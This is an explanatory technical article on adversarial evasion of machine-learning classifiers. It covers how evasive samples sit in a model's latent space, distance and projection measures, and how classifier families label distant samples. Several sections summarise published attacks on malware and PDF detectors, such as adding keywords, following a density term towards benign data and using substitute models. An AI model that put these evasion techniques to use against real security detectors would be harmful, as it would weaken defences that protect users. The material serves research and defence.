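# Latent-space analysis of classifier evasion: explaining misses by where adversarial samples sit relative to the training data

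## Evasive samples, latent spaces and classifier families

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate email. A machine-learning classifier learns its rule from labelled examples, the training data, and its developers measure its accuracy on examples they held back, the test data. That accuracy is a poor guide to how the classifier handles inputs made to evade it. In latent-space analysis of classifier evasion, researchers convert these inputs into the numerical features that a trained model computes, and measure where those features lie relative to the features of the training data.

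*Towards resilient machine learning for ransomware detection* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reports a detector that was 98.9% accurate on real test data but caught none of 1,257 machine-generated attack logs. The method addresses failures like this one, which the accuracy figure does not reveal. The logs' position in the feature space may explain the misses. They may have fallen in a region with no training data, or among the logs of harmless programs. These two explanations call for different repairs and have different implications for other classifiers, since classifiers that use the same features can still disagree about the same point.

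### Evasive samples and ordinary errors

An evasive sample is an input made or altered so that a classifier assigns it to the wrong class. An adversarial example is an evasive sample made by slightly changing a real input, such as by adding a faint pattern to a photograph. A generated sample is an evasive sample created entirely by a generative model, which is trained to produce new data resembling its training data.

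Published usage is looser than this. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls any input an adversarial example if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake, and its cases include spam images that senders compose from scratch. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, lists the idea that the change must be minimal as a misconception. An attacker normally wants the wrong answer with high confidence and will alter the input as far as the task allows, which for malware means that it must still work.

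Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) formally relate the narrow and broad senses in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. Let *o*(*x*) be the label that people would give to an input *x*, and *f*(*x*) the classifier's label. The broad set contains every recognisable input with *o*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*). The narrow set contains only those that also lie within a small distance ε of a test image that has the same true label and that the classifier labels correctly.

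Song and colleagues attacked two classifiers of handwritten digits that came with mathematical guarantees against small changes. The stronger classifier's guarantee was that changes of size up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could fool it on at most 5.8% of images. The attackers searched a generative model for digits that the classifier got wrong, without restricting themselves to small changes to existing images. Human annotators confirmed 88.8% of these as the intended digit. Annotators were needed because a generated image has no original to take its label from. When researchers alter an existing image, they usually assume that a small enough change leaves its true class the same.

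Song and colleagues define their broad set without reference to an attacker, so it also includes ordinary test errors. An evasive miss differs from these in how the input was chosen. Test error estimates how often a classifier is wrong on random draws from the source that supplied the training data. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, so a failure too rare to appear in any test set is as useful to an attacker as a common one. Biggio and Roli attribute part of the problem to training. In a region with few training examples, a learning algorithm can assign any class with almost no increase in its training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so nothing corrects a bad assignment.

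Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attack procedure that ignores the classifier defines a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples from it and retrain. If the procedure depends on the classifier's parameters, retraining can change the distribution, and a map of current misses may be a poor guide to the retrained classifier's misses.

### How a network turns an input into a feature vector

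A neural network takes its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or a code for each event in a log. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that sets negative values to zero. The numbers a layer produces for an input are the input's feature vector at that layer. Each feature vector can be treated as a point in a latent space, which is the space of internal feature vectors that a trained model computes from its inputs.

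The penultimate layer produces the last feature vector before the output layer. The output layer computes one weighted sum of these features per class and predicts the class with the largest sum. The boundary between any two classes is therefore flat in this feature space, even if it is highly curved in the space of raw inputs. Training tends to adjust the earlier layers so that these flat boundaries separate the classes well.

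The penultimate layer is also convenient because it is often small. The ransomware detector of Chen and colleagues, for example, reduces a log of 3,000 event codes to 32 numbers. Researchers can also replace the output layer with another classifier trained on the same feature vectors. Biggio and Roli describe such an arrangement in the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot, which feeds features from a deep network's penultimate layer to a separate classifier for 28 kinds of object.

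### Three latent spaces

In this literature, "latent space" refers to several things, and a sample's position in one may not match its position in another.

Many studies use the attacked classifier's penultimate layer. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) did so in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* because they expected deep layers to straighten out the tangled shapes that classes form in the raw input. This layer is a direct choice because the prediction depends on the input only through the layer's output vector. However, a misclassified input must lie on the wrong side of the flat boundary in this space, so finding it there doesn't explain the error. The informative measurements are how far past the boundary it lies and how close it is to training data.

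Other studies train a separate encoder. An autoencoder pairs an encoder, which compresses an input into a short code, with a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the code. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) examines attacks on a network's intermediate features. The genuine and tampered features can overlap so heavily that detectors working on the raw features struggle to separate them. After a variational autoencoder (a type that learns a smooth distribution of codes) encodes them, the tampered features show a noticeable shift, and the decoder rebuilds them less accurately. But the attacker in this study also uses a variational autoencoder, making the samples by interpolating between codes, so some of the shift may come from that method.

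The remaining latent space is the input noise of a generator. Song and colleagues searched this space in a generative adversarial network, where a generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image. The attacker looks for vectors whose images fool the classifier. A sample's position in this space shows how it was generated but gives no direct information about the classifier's features.

*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) adjusted a generator's noise vectors to defeat a detector of AI-generated images, using the prompt "a photo of a cat". In a three-dimensional projection, the successful vectors were intermingled with the random ones from which the search had started. This is weak evidence about noise space in general, because the search allowed at most 50 steps from each starting point and the projection reduces 16,384 numbers per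 vector to three. It is also no evidence that the resulting images are scattered in the detector's own feature space.

### The data manifold and blind spots

The manifold hypothesis is that real data with very many dimensions lie near a surface with far fewer. For example, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset of 784-pixel images of the letters A to J for *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. The letter, the font and a few numbers for shift, shear, size and rotation determine everything in each image. Almost any other setting of the 784 pixels would look like static. The surface that the real images occupy is called the data manifold. Samples on it are on-manifold, and samples away from it are off-manifold.

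Feinman and colleagues reasoned that a change with no meaning to a human viewer must push an image off the manifold. Later work disputes this assumption as a general rule. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks restricted to an approximation of the manifold succeeded more often than off-manifold attacks. Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold, and they class these as generalization errors, meaning ordinary mistakes that an attacker deliberately searched for. The question is difficult partly because nobody knows the true manifold of natural photographs. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) points out that one can be certain an example has left the manifold only when one controls the process that generates the data.

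A blind spot is a region with little or no training data in which the classifier still gives a confident answer. A valid input can fall into one because blind spots depend on what the training set happened to include, whereas the manifold concerns which inputs could occur. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) gives the example of a digit slightly darker than those in the dataset, which people can still read easily. The paper uses the term a little differently, for images that are not themselves adversarial but can still be made so by small changes after adversarial training, the practice of training a classifier on adversarial examples. It reports that this applies to about half the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Chen and colleagues use "blind spot" for generated logs whose features lie closer to harmless training data than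 to ransomware, which does not establish whether the region is empty of training data.

### Classifier families

A classifier family is a group of classifiers with the same form of decision rule. Families that agree closely on ordinary data can still label regions that contain no such data quite differently.

*Linear* classifiers multiply each feature by a fixed weight, add the results and compare the total with a threshold, which gives a flat boundary. Examples are a network's output layer and the linear support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary to leave a wide margin between the classes. The score keeps growing with distance from the boundary, so a point far from all data can get a very confident label.

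*Gaussian* classifiers model each class as a bell-shaped (normal) distribution and assign a new point to the class most likely to have produced it, taking into account how common each class is. Examples include naive Bayes, in its usual form for continuous features, and linear discriminant analysis. Linear discriminant analysis gives every class's distribution the same shape, so its boundary is flat, like a linear classifier's.

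*Tree-based* classifiers split the space into boxes by testing one feature at a time against a threshold, and each box has its own label or score. Random forests and XGBoost combine many such trees. The outermost boxes are unbounded, so the label at the edge of the data extends outward indefinitely.

*Kernel* classifiers compare a new point with stored training points using a similarity measure. With an RBF kernel, similarity falls towards zero as two points move apart. The boundary can curve around clusters of data, and the score approaches a constant far from every stored point.

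*Nearest-neighbour* classifiers give a point the most common label among the closest training points, however distant these may be.

A classifier's detection rate, the share of evasive samples it still labels correctly, depends on both the classifier and the attack. Biggio and Roli describe a detector for malicious PDF files, an SVM with an RBF kernel, whose designers attacked it in 2013 as aggressively as they could and evaded it with only 0.025% of the malicious files. The designers credited the nonlinear transformation, and for some years a nonlinear boundary seemed to be protection in itself. Biggio and Roli argue instead that the attack was suited to linear classifiers. They note that attacks following the gradient of a nonlinear classifier's score later evaded nonlinear SVMs too.

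### Where a missed sample can lie

Researchers usually group evasive samples by the attack that produced them. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a terminology report, arranges the field by type of learning method, stage of attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Latent-space analysis instead groups evasive samples by their position in latent space, where a missed sample may lie among the wrong class's training data, between the classes, or far from all training data.

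A sample *among the wrong class's training data* has features like those of genuine members of that class. Biggio and Roli observe that if the features are indistinguishable, no learning algorithm can tell the samples apart, and only changing the features will help. But a boundary with enough curvature may still separate a sample that is only close to the wrong class.

The label of a sample *between the classes* depends on exactly where the classifier places its boundary. Two classifiers can disagree on such samples and still have nearly the same test accuracy, because few test samples fall in that gap.

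When a sample lies *far from all training data*, the classifier's label for it is an extrapolation that depends heavily on the form of the decision rule. If the classifier is confident anyway, the sample is in a blind spot. Defenders can also reject any input whose features lie too far from known examples.

Feinman and colleagues divide off-manifold adversarial examples in a similar way, treating distance to the wrong class and distance to the decision boundary separately. Samples far from the wrong class's data are the easiest for their density measure to catch, while those close to that data and well past the boundary are much harder. The two distances vary separately in practice. *USAD* (2026), using 64 penultimate-layer features, finds that distance to the boundary differs between attacks and is smallest for the fast gradient sign method, which changes the input in a single step.

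A sample can also move relative to the training data as an attack proceeds. Feinman and colleagues followed a few handwritten digits through an attack made in many small steps. Around each digit, the estimated density of training data from the true class fell and that from the wrong class rose. The two estimates usually crossed near the step at which the predicted label changed. In the iCub experiments that Biggio and Roli report, rejecting inputs far from the training data worked only against small changes to the image. Larger changes made the features indistinguishable from those of the target class, although the image still looked nothing like the target object.

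Samples in the same position also do not necessarily share a cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit brittle but predictive features, meaning real regularities in the data that a small change can overturn, from those that do not directly use such features. A batch of misses may well mix causes and positions, and its average distance can then be one at which none of the samples lies.

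## How a sample's position in latent space is measured

To locate an evasive sample, a researcher chooses a latent space and embeds the training data, real data held back from training, and the evasive samples in it by computing their feature vectors. The researcher then computes how far the held-out and evasive samples lie from each class of training data and compares the two sets of distances. A projection, a two- or three-dimensional picture of the latent space, should come last because it discards information that the distances keep.

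### Choosing a space and embedding the data

The same distance can mean different things in different layers. Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k∗ Distribution*, examined ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They called a class fractured if most of its images have an image of another class among their closest few neighbours. All 1,000 classes were fractured at two intermediate layers, compared with 837 at the penultimate layer. An evasive image that is close to the wrong class at an intermediate layer therefore has that in common with most ordinary images.

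Layers can also encode the same concept along different directions, so their feature vectors are not directly comparable. *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in language models by training a linear probe at each layer, a small classifier that predicts a label from that layer's features, and using the probes as a common axis. This makes the layers comparable only with respect to the label the probes predict.

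All three sets of inputs must pass through the same preprocessing and the same fixed network. Some networks drop features at random during training, or normalise each input using the others in its batch. Researchers have to switch both off, or a sample's position may change for reasons unrelated to the attack.

The training data cannot also serve as the baseline. The network was trained on these examples, so their features usually lie closer to their own class than the features of new examples do. Each training example is also its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.

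### Mean distance to a class

Let *z* be the sample's feature vector and *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ those of a class's training examples. The mean distance to the class is

(1/*n*) Σ ‖*z* − *x*ᵢ‖,

where ‖·‖ is straight-line length and Σ adds over the *n* examples. Squaring each distance before averaging gives a measure that is easier to analyse. Let μ be the class mean and write *z* − *x*ᵢ as (*z* − μ) + (μ − *x*ᵢ). Then

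‖*z* − *x*ᵢ‖² = ‖*z* − μ‖² + 2(*z* − μ)·(μ − *x*ᵢ) + ‖μ − *x*ᵢ‖².

The differences μ − *x*ᵢ add up to zero over the class, so the middle term vanishes in the average:

mean squared distance = ‖*z* − μ‖² + *V*.

Here *V* is the class's total variance, the mean squared distance of its examples from μ. The measure uses only two properties of the class, its centre μ and its total variance *V*.

Now compare two classes. Let the benign class have mean *b* and total variance *V*, and the malicious class mean *m* and total variance *W*. Subtracting the benign score from the malicious one gives

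2*z*·(*b* − *m*) + ‖*m*‖² − ‖*b*‖² + *W* − *V*.

The ‖*z*‖² terms cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so calling a sample "closer to benign" on this measure is itself a linear classification. If a linear output layer missed the sample, the comparison may only restate the miss.

In a two-dimensional example, the benign mean is at (0, 0), the malicious mean is at (4, 0), and each class has a total variance of 2, spread equally in all directions. Two malicious samples, *g1* = (1, 0) and *g2* = (1, 8), have the following mean squared distances.

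| Sample | To benign class | To malicious class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g1* | 1 + 2 = 3 | 9 + 2 = 11 | 8 |
| *g2* | 65 + 2 = 67 | 73 + 2 = 75 | 8 |
| New benign point, on average | 2 + 2 = 4 | 18 + 2 = 20 | 16 |

Both samples are closer to the benign class by 8, because the second coordinate cancels in the difference. But a new benign point scores about 4 against its own class, so *g1* lies among the benign data and *g2* lies far from both classes. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate must give *g1* and *g2* the same label, but other classifier families can label them differently.

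The constant *W* − *V* also makes a more scattered class look farther away. If the benign total variance rose from 2 to 12, *g1* would score 13 against the benign class and 11 against the malicious one. It would count as closer to malicious, even though it is still one unit from the benign mean and three from the malicious mean.

The identity is exact only for squared distances. Mean unsquared distances have no such simple form, but they also average over the whole class and hide its shape.

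### Measures that use more of the data

The *k-nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance *r*ₖ from *z* to the *k*th closest training example of a class. It can reveal gaps in a class that the distance to the class mean does not. For example, a sample in the hollow centre of a ring-shaped class is at the class mean but far from every member. However, adding examples to a class shrinks the distance, so the larger of two classes tends to look nearer. With a small *k*, a few mislabelled examples can also make an evasive sample look well placed.

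The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far *z* lies from the class mean relative to the class's spread in that direction:

√[(*z* − μ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*z* − μ)].

*S* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose the benign class in the example had variance 0.04 along the first axis and 1.96 along the second. The total variance would still be 2 and *g1* would still score 3, but *g1* would lie five standard deviations from the benign mean. This measure's weakness is that it treats each class as a single ellipsoid. If a class forms two separate clusters, its mean falls in the gap between them, and a sample at that mean gets a distance of zero. When a class has no more examples than features, *S* has no inverse, and the researcher must alter *S* before using the formula.

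*Kernel density* estimates how concentrated the training data are around *z*. Up to a constant, it is

(1/*n*) Σ exp(−‖*z* − *x*ᵢ‖² / 2*h*²),

where the bandwidth *h* sets how quickly an example's influence fades. Feinman and colleagues' density measure is of this kind. With a very small *h*, the estimate is practically zero everywhere except at the training examples. With a very large *h*, each term is close to 1 − ‖*z* − *x*ᵢ‖²/2*h*², so comparing two classes' densities turns back into comparing their mean squared distances. Ratios of densities can also mislead. If both classes in the example are normally distributed, benign density exceeds malicious density by a factor of about 55 at both *g1* and *g2*. The benign density itself separates the two samples, since at *g2* it is roughly 10⁻¹⁴ of its value at *g1*.

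*Local intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent directions in which the data spread out near a point. If doubling a small radius around the point multiplies the amount of data inside by 2ᵐ, the dimension is *m*. A common estimate uses the distances *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ to the *k* nearest examples:

−1 / [(1/*k*) Σ log(*r*ᵢ/*r*ₖ)].

The estimate depends only on the ratios between the neighbours' distances, so it does not show how far away the neighbours are or which class they belong to. However, it can still be higher when the neighbours are far away. Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7, while neighbours at 11, 12, 13 and 14 give 8.5. A high value can therefore mean either that the data around the sample spread in many directions or that the sample is far from all its neighbours.

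The expected local dimension of adversarial examples also depends on the space in which it is measured. Razmjoo, Sharifian and Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, cite earlier work that found higher local dimension for adversarial examples than for natural inputs in hidden layers. They studied gradients instead, which are the directions in which training would adjust the network's weights for a given input. In that space, they predicted a lower dimension for adversarial inputs and reported a consistent gap between the two groups. Because they define each gradient using the sample's true label, part of the gap may reflect the network's errors on the attacked inputs.

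*Reconstruction error* needs an autoencoder. With encoder *E* and decoder *D*, the error for an input *x* is

‖*x* − *D*(*E*(*x*))‖².

A large reconstruction error suggests that the input differs from the autoencoder's training data. A small error is weaker evidence that the input resembles that data, because some autoencoders reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well, and plain images are easy to reconstruct even when they are unusual. Researchers also can't use the error to tell which class an input resembles unless they train a separate autoencoder for each class.

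### Rescaling the latent axes

A classifier's predictions do not determine the scale of its latent axes. Suppose the output layer computes its class scores as *Wz* + *c*, where *W* is now the matrix of output weights. Multiply every feature vector by an invertible matrix *A* and replace *W* with *WA*⁻¹. The new scores are

(*WA*⁻¹)(*Az*) + *c* = *Wz* + *c*,

which are identical for every input. In a network that sets negative feature values to zero, anyone can make such a change by hand. They multiply the weights and bias that produce one feature by a positive number, then divide the output weights on that feature by the same number.

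If *A* shrinks the second axis of the example to a tenth of its length, *g2* moves to (1, 0.8) and the benign total variance falls from 2 to 1.01. The score of *g2* against the benign class drops from 67 to 2.65, while a new benign point now scores 2.02 on average. *g2* was far from all the data and now scores close to an average benign point, although no prediction has changed. In general, stretching or shrinking the axes by different amounts changes straight-line distances and can change which training example is nearest.

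Unlike the other distances, the Mahalanobis distance does not change if the researcher recomputes the covariance in the new coordinates. The covariance becomes *ASA*ᵀ, the factors of *A* cancel, and *g2* stays about 8.1 standard deviations from the benign mean. For the other distances, scaling each feature to unit variance before measuring removes the effect of stretching individual axes but not of mixing them. A finding that depends on raw distances in one network is therefore stronger if it also holds after this scaling.

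### Comparing distances with held-out data

Researchers can use held-out data to find which distances are normal in a given space. If the benign class in the example is normally distributed, about 39% of new benign points score lower than *g1* against their own class, and fewer than one in 10¹⁴ score higher than *g2*. Because a batch may mix samples like *g1* and *g2*, researchers should report a percentile for each sample rather than an average for the batch.

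This baseline matters more as the number of features grows, because distances become more alike. Suppose a class has *D* independent, normally distributed features, each with variance 1. The squared distance between two members averages 2*D* and has a standard deviation of √(8*D*), so its relative spread is √(2/*D*), which is 25% for 32 features and about 3% for 2,000. A nearest neighbour is then barely closer than a random member of the class, and a difference of a few per cent in distance can be highly unusual. Features in real networks are correlated, so the effective number of dimensions is lower and the effect is weaker.

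An unusually small distance can also be abnormal. In the same class, the squared distance from the mean to a typical member is about *D*, half the squared distance between two typical members. A sample at the mean is therefore closer to most members than they are to one another, but no real member lies near the mean.

### What projections preserve and distort

According to *LatentFlow* (2026), scatterplots remain the dominant way to display latent spaces once a method such as PCA, t-SNE or UMAP has reduced them to two or three dimensions.

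PCA, or principal component analysis, keeps the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most and drops the rest. Projecting onto these directions can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so points that look far apart in a plot are far apart in the full space, but points that look close may be far apart too. In the two-dimensional example, with classes of equal size, the variance is 5 along the first axis and 1 along the second. A one-dimensional PCA plot of the training data therefore keeps only the first axis, and *g1* and *g2* land on the same spot. Reporting each sample's distance from the plotted line or plane would distinguish them, because this distance is 0 for *g1* and 8 for *g2*.

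The t-SNE method tries to preserve neighbourhoods instead. It gives each pair of points a similarity proportional to

exp(−‖*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

scaled so that each point's similarities to all the others add up to 1, and then averages the two directions for each pair. A setting called perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that count, determines each width σᵢ. In the picture, the similarity of two points is proportional to 1/(1 + ‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²), where *y*ᵢ and *y*ⱼ are their plotted positions. The method moves the plotted points until the two sets of similarities match as closely as it can make them.

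The scaling step discards information because adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies all of a point's similarities by one factor, which the scaling cancels. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this to prove that any well-clustered t-SNE picture can also come from data whose clusters are barely separated. They built such a dataset to match a real one of 2,638 cells. Its picture was almost indistinguishable from the original's, and each point's neighbours kept the same order, but the clusters in the data were far less distinct. A wide gap between benign and malicious data in a t-SNE picture therefore does not show how far apart they are in the latent space.

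Outliers are a more serious problem for the study of blind spots. A point's similarities to the others add up to 1 however remote it is, so t-SNE draws an outlier towards its nearest neighbours. Bergam and colleagues prove that, in a large dataset, no finished t-SNE plot can separate one point from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice they seldom saw a gap of more than 0.2 times that width. They also plotted 5,050 financial records, including 50 fraudulent ones that lay apart from the others in the original 30 dimensions. PCA kept most of the frauds separate, but t-SNE mixed them in with ordinary records. t-SNE can likewise place a sample like *g2* at the edge of the benign cluster or inside it.

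Adding samples to a plot can also change how the existing data is arranged. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added a single point at their overall mean. Because distances between points become similar in high dimensions, the added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot. UMAP, a related method that plots data from a graph of nearest neighbours, was less sensitive to a single added point, but several could still change the shape of the clusters considerably. Researchers who plot evasive samples with training data should therefore also plot the training data alone.

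*Unveiling High Dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues) reviews 133 papers on the unreliability of projections. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines 136 papers that used projections to analyse data visually, 44% of which gave no reason for their choice of method. Based on earlier tests and user studies, Jeon, Park and colleagues judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for assessing how well classes separate, how far apart clusters or points are, or how dense a cluster is. Much of a latent-space account of evasion depends on those unsuitable uses.

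The two groups disagree about outliers. The outlier task in the 2026 review includes deciding whether a point belongs to a cluster, and a picture may be good enough for that without showing how far away the point is. The proof by Bergam and colleagues is more relevant evidence for deciding whether an evasive sample lies far from all the training data.

### Reading the full space: k∗ distributions and DNN-GP

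Kotyan and colleagues designed their measure to avoid projection. For each sample, they rank all the others by distance, nearest first, and find the first one from a different class. Its rank is the sample's *k∗* value. The *k∗* distribution is the set of these values for a whole class, each divided by the number of samples in the class. If most values are low, the class is fractured into small groups with other classes in between. If most are high, the class forms one cluster. A roughly even spread indicates overlap with other classes. The formal test uses the distribution's skewness, which measures how lopsided it is. A skewness above 0.5 means the class is fractured, and one below −0.5 means it is clustered.

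On one set of ResNet-50 features, t-SNE and UMAP showed tight clusters, while PCA and Isomap showed overlapping classes. The *k∗* distributions described each class separately. Airplanes formed a cluster, cars overlapped with other classes, and bicycles were fractured. The network still classified 97.5% of the bicycles correctly, because a class can be split into several pieces that are each on the right side of the decision boundary.

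*k∗* is also a poor guide to whether an attack has succeeded. Kotyan and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 by changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range, which reduced its accuracy from 76% to zero. The number of fractured classes at the output layer rose from 935 to 980. Rotating the images by 30 degrees fractured slightly more classes, 983, but accuracy was still 54%. Five classes remained clustered under the attack even though the network misclassified almost all of their images, which can happen when images of one class move together into the wrong region and stay neighbours.

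Because *k∗* uses ranks, it doesn't change when all distances grow by the same factor, and researchers can use it to compare spaces with different numbers of features. But it discards absolute distance, as Kotyan and colleagues acknowledge. If *g1* and *g2* were given their true label, each would probably have a benign point as its nearest neighbour and so the lowest possible *k∗*, although only *g1* lies among the benign data.

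In *DNN-GP*, Wang, Hu and colleagues measure distances in the space of a separate encoder, which they train on the original data without using the attacked classifier. For CIFAR-10 images, the encoder produces an 8-by-8 grid of vectors. The method matches each vector to the nearest of 512 learned reference vectors, called concepts. One matrix records the matched concept at each grid position, and another records the distance between the vector and that concept. A decoder rebuilds the image from the matched concepts, and training reduces both the reconstruction error and the distance between the encoder's vectors and the concepts.

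The team summarised these matrices as features and compared original with attacked images using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic *D* is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for fully separate ones. Every attack gave a *p*-value below 0.05, which the team took as evidence of significant disparities. But for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, *D* was only 0.002, so the two cumulative curves never differed by more than about 0.2 percentage points. A gap that small is significant only with about a million values in each group. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the test probably pooled many values from each image. Values from the same image are not independent, which makes the *p*-values too small.

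The raw distances have the same limit. Large changes made with the fast gradient sign method shifted the distribution of each image's average distance enough to form a separate peak. For subtler attacks, including one that altered only three pixels, the distributions for original and attacked images overlapped. DeepFool also changed the matched concept in only 1% to 4% of images at any given position in the grid, compared with 64% to 72% for the large gradient-sign changes. An attack can change a classifier's answer while leaving the image almost where it was in another model's latent space.

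## Experiments comparing classifier families on the same evasive samples

Classifier families treat regions of latent space without training data differently, so a sample's position alone does not determine the label it receives. Researchers have compared classifier families under attack since at least 2013, and their rankings conflict. How each family classifies samples away from its training data explains some of the conflict.

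### Decision rules far from the training data

This example reuses the malicious samples *g1* = (1, 0), which lies among the benign data, and *g2* = (1, 8), which lies far from both classes. The class means are (0, 0) for benign and (4, 0) for malicious, with variance 1 along each axis. A positive score means malicious.

A *linear* classifier scores a point *z* as *w*·*z* + *b*, where *w* holds the feature weights. Moving a distance *t* along a unit vector *u* changes the score by *t*(*w*·*u*), so the score keeps changing in every direction that is not parallel to the boundary. With the boundary halfway between the means, the score is the first coordinate minus 2, which is −1 for both samples. The classifier labels both benign, and would do the same for a point at (1, 8000).

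A *tree* gives every point in a leaf the same score, however far out the leaf extends. A single split at 2 on the first axis puts *g1* and *g2* in the same leaf. If the classes are normally distributed and equally common, about 98% of the training points in that leaf are benign, so the tree classifies both samples as benign with about 98% confidence.

A *Gaussian* classifier with equally common classes uses only the ratio of their densities. With equal variances, the ratio is about 55 at both samples, so each has a 98% probability of being benign, however low the densities are at *g2*. If each class has its own variances, as in quadratic discriminant analysis and the usual form of naive Bayes, the class with the larger variance in a given direction has the higher density far enough out in that direction. If the malicious variance were 2 along each axis, the classifier would still label *g1*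 benign, by a factor of about 11.5, but would label *g2* malicious, by a factor of roughly 770,000. In all of these cases, it gives the chosen class a probability above 90%.

A *nearest-neighbour* classifier uses only the order of the distances. With one stored example at each class mean, *g2* is 8.06 from the benign example and 8.54 from the malicious one, so the only vote is for benign. With real data, the label of such a point depends on the training examples that happen to lie farthest out in its direction.

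An *SVM with an RBF kernel* computes

Σ αᵢ*y*ᵢ exp(−γ‖*z* − *x*ᵢ‖²) + *b*,

where the sum runs over stored training points *x*ᵢ (the support points), αᵢ is a point's weight, *y*ᵢ is +1 for malicious and −1 for benign, and γ sets how quickly similarity fades. Far from every support point the sum vanishes and only *b* remains. With one support point at each class mean, weights of 1, γ = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2, the scores are

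*g1*: exp(−4.5) − exp(−0.5) + 0.2 ≈ −0.40

*g2*: exp(−36.5) − exp(−32.5) + 0.2 ≈ 0.20.

This machine misses *g1* and catches *g2*. It catches *g2* without recognizing any malicious features, because it labels any file that far from the training data malicious by default, even a harmless one. With *b* = −0.2, the default is benign and the machine misses both samples.

| Decision rule | *g1* | *g2* |
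|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary at 2 | benign | benign |
| Single tree split at 2 | benign | benign |
| Gaussian, equal variances | benign | benign |
| Gaussian, malicious variance doubled | benign | malicious |
| One nearest neighbour | benign | benign |
| RBF SVM, *b* = 0.2 | benign | malicious |
| RBF SVM, *b* = −0.2 | benign | benign |

None of the rules detects *g1*. Their results differ only on *g2*, where the difference can depend as much on a setting within a family as on the family itself.

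### The density term in evasion attacks

The sign of *b* also changes the attacker's task. If the default is benign, the boundary encloses the malicious class, and an attacker only has to move a sample away from known malicious data. If the default is malicious, it encloses the benign class, and the attacker has to imitate benign data. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack, first published in 2013, that covers both cases.

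The basic attack changes a malicious sample step by step in the direction that lowers the classifier's score *s*(*x*) fastest. It can stall in a region without training data, where the score is nearly flat. The RBF machine above is an example: at *g2* the slope of its score is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, so an attacker who starts there has almost nothing to follow. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards closeness to benign data. The attacker minimises

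*s*(*x*) − (λ/*n*) Σ *k*((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*),

while keeping *x* within a set distance of the original sample. The second term is a kernel density estimate over *n* benign examples, with similarity measure *k*, bandwidth *h* and weight λ. With λ = 0 the attack follows the score alone. With a large λ it moves towards regions where benign examples are dense.

Biggio and colleagues altered a handwritten 3 until a linear SVM labelled it a 7. Without the density term, the classifier reliably mislabelled the altered image, but the image hardly resembled a 7. With the term, it looked like a mixture of the two digits.

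Biggio and colleagues then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 benign files and about 100 keyword counts as features. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but could not remove any, since removing objects tends to corrupt a file. When the attack followed only the classifier's score, it almost always evaded the linear SVM after adding 5 to 10 keywords. The RBF SVM was harder to evade, and small neural networks seemed much more robust than either SVM. The researchers traced this last result to flat regions in the networks' scores, which stopped the attack after a few steps for most files.

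The density term weakened this ranking. It made the attack less effective against the linear SVM, where the attack already worked and imitating benign files only made it less direct. The attack became much more effective against an RBF SVM and improved even more against the neural networks. Much of the networks' apparent robustness had come from the attack's failure to find samples that evaded them. Attackers could also succeed without the real classifier, since attacks computed on a substitute trained on 100 files were only slightly less effective.

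Biggio and colleagues suggested that defenders penalise a classifier for labelling empty regions benign, so that its boundary encloses the benign class more tightly. They expected this to cause more false alarms.

### Rejecting distant samples: the iCub study

A defender can also decline to label samples that lie far from the training data. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) tested this option on the iCub robot's vision system in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* The system's classifier uses 4,096 features from a pretrained network to recognize 28 objects, four each of seven types such as cups and plates. From about 20,000 images, the team used the first 100 of each object, 2,800 in total, for the attack experiments. They ran a second set of tests on seven easily distinguished objects, using 700 images.

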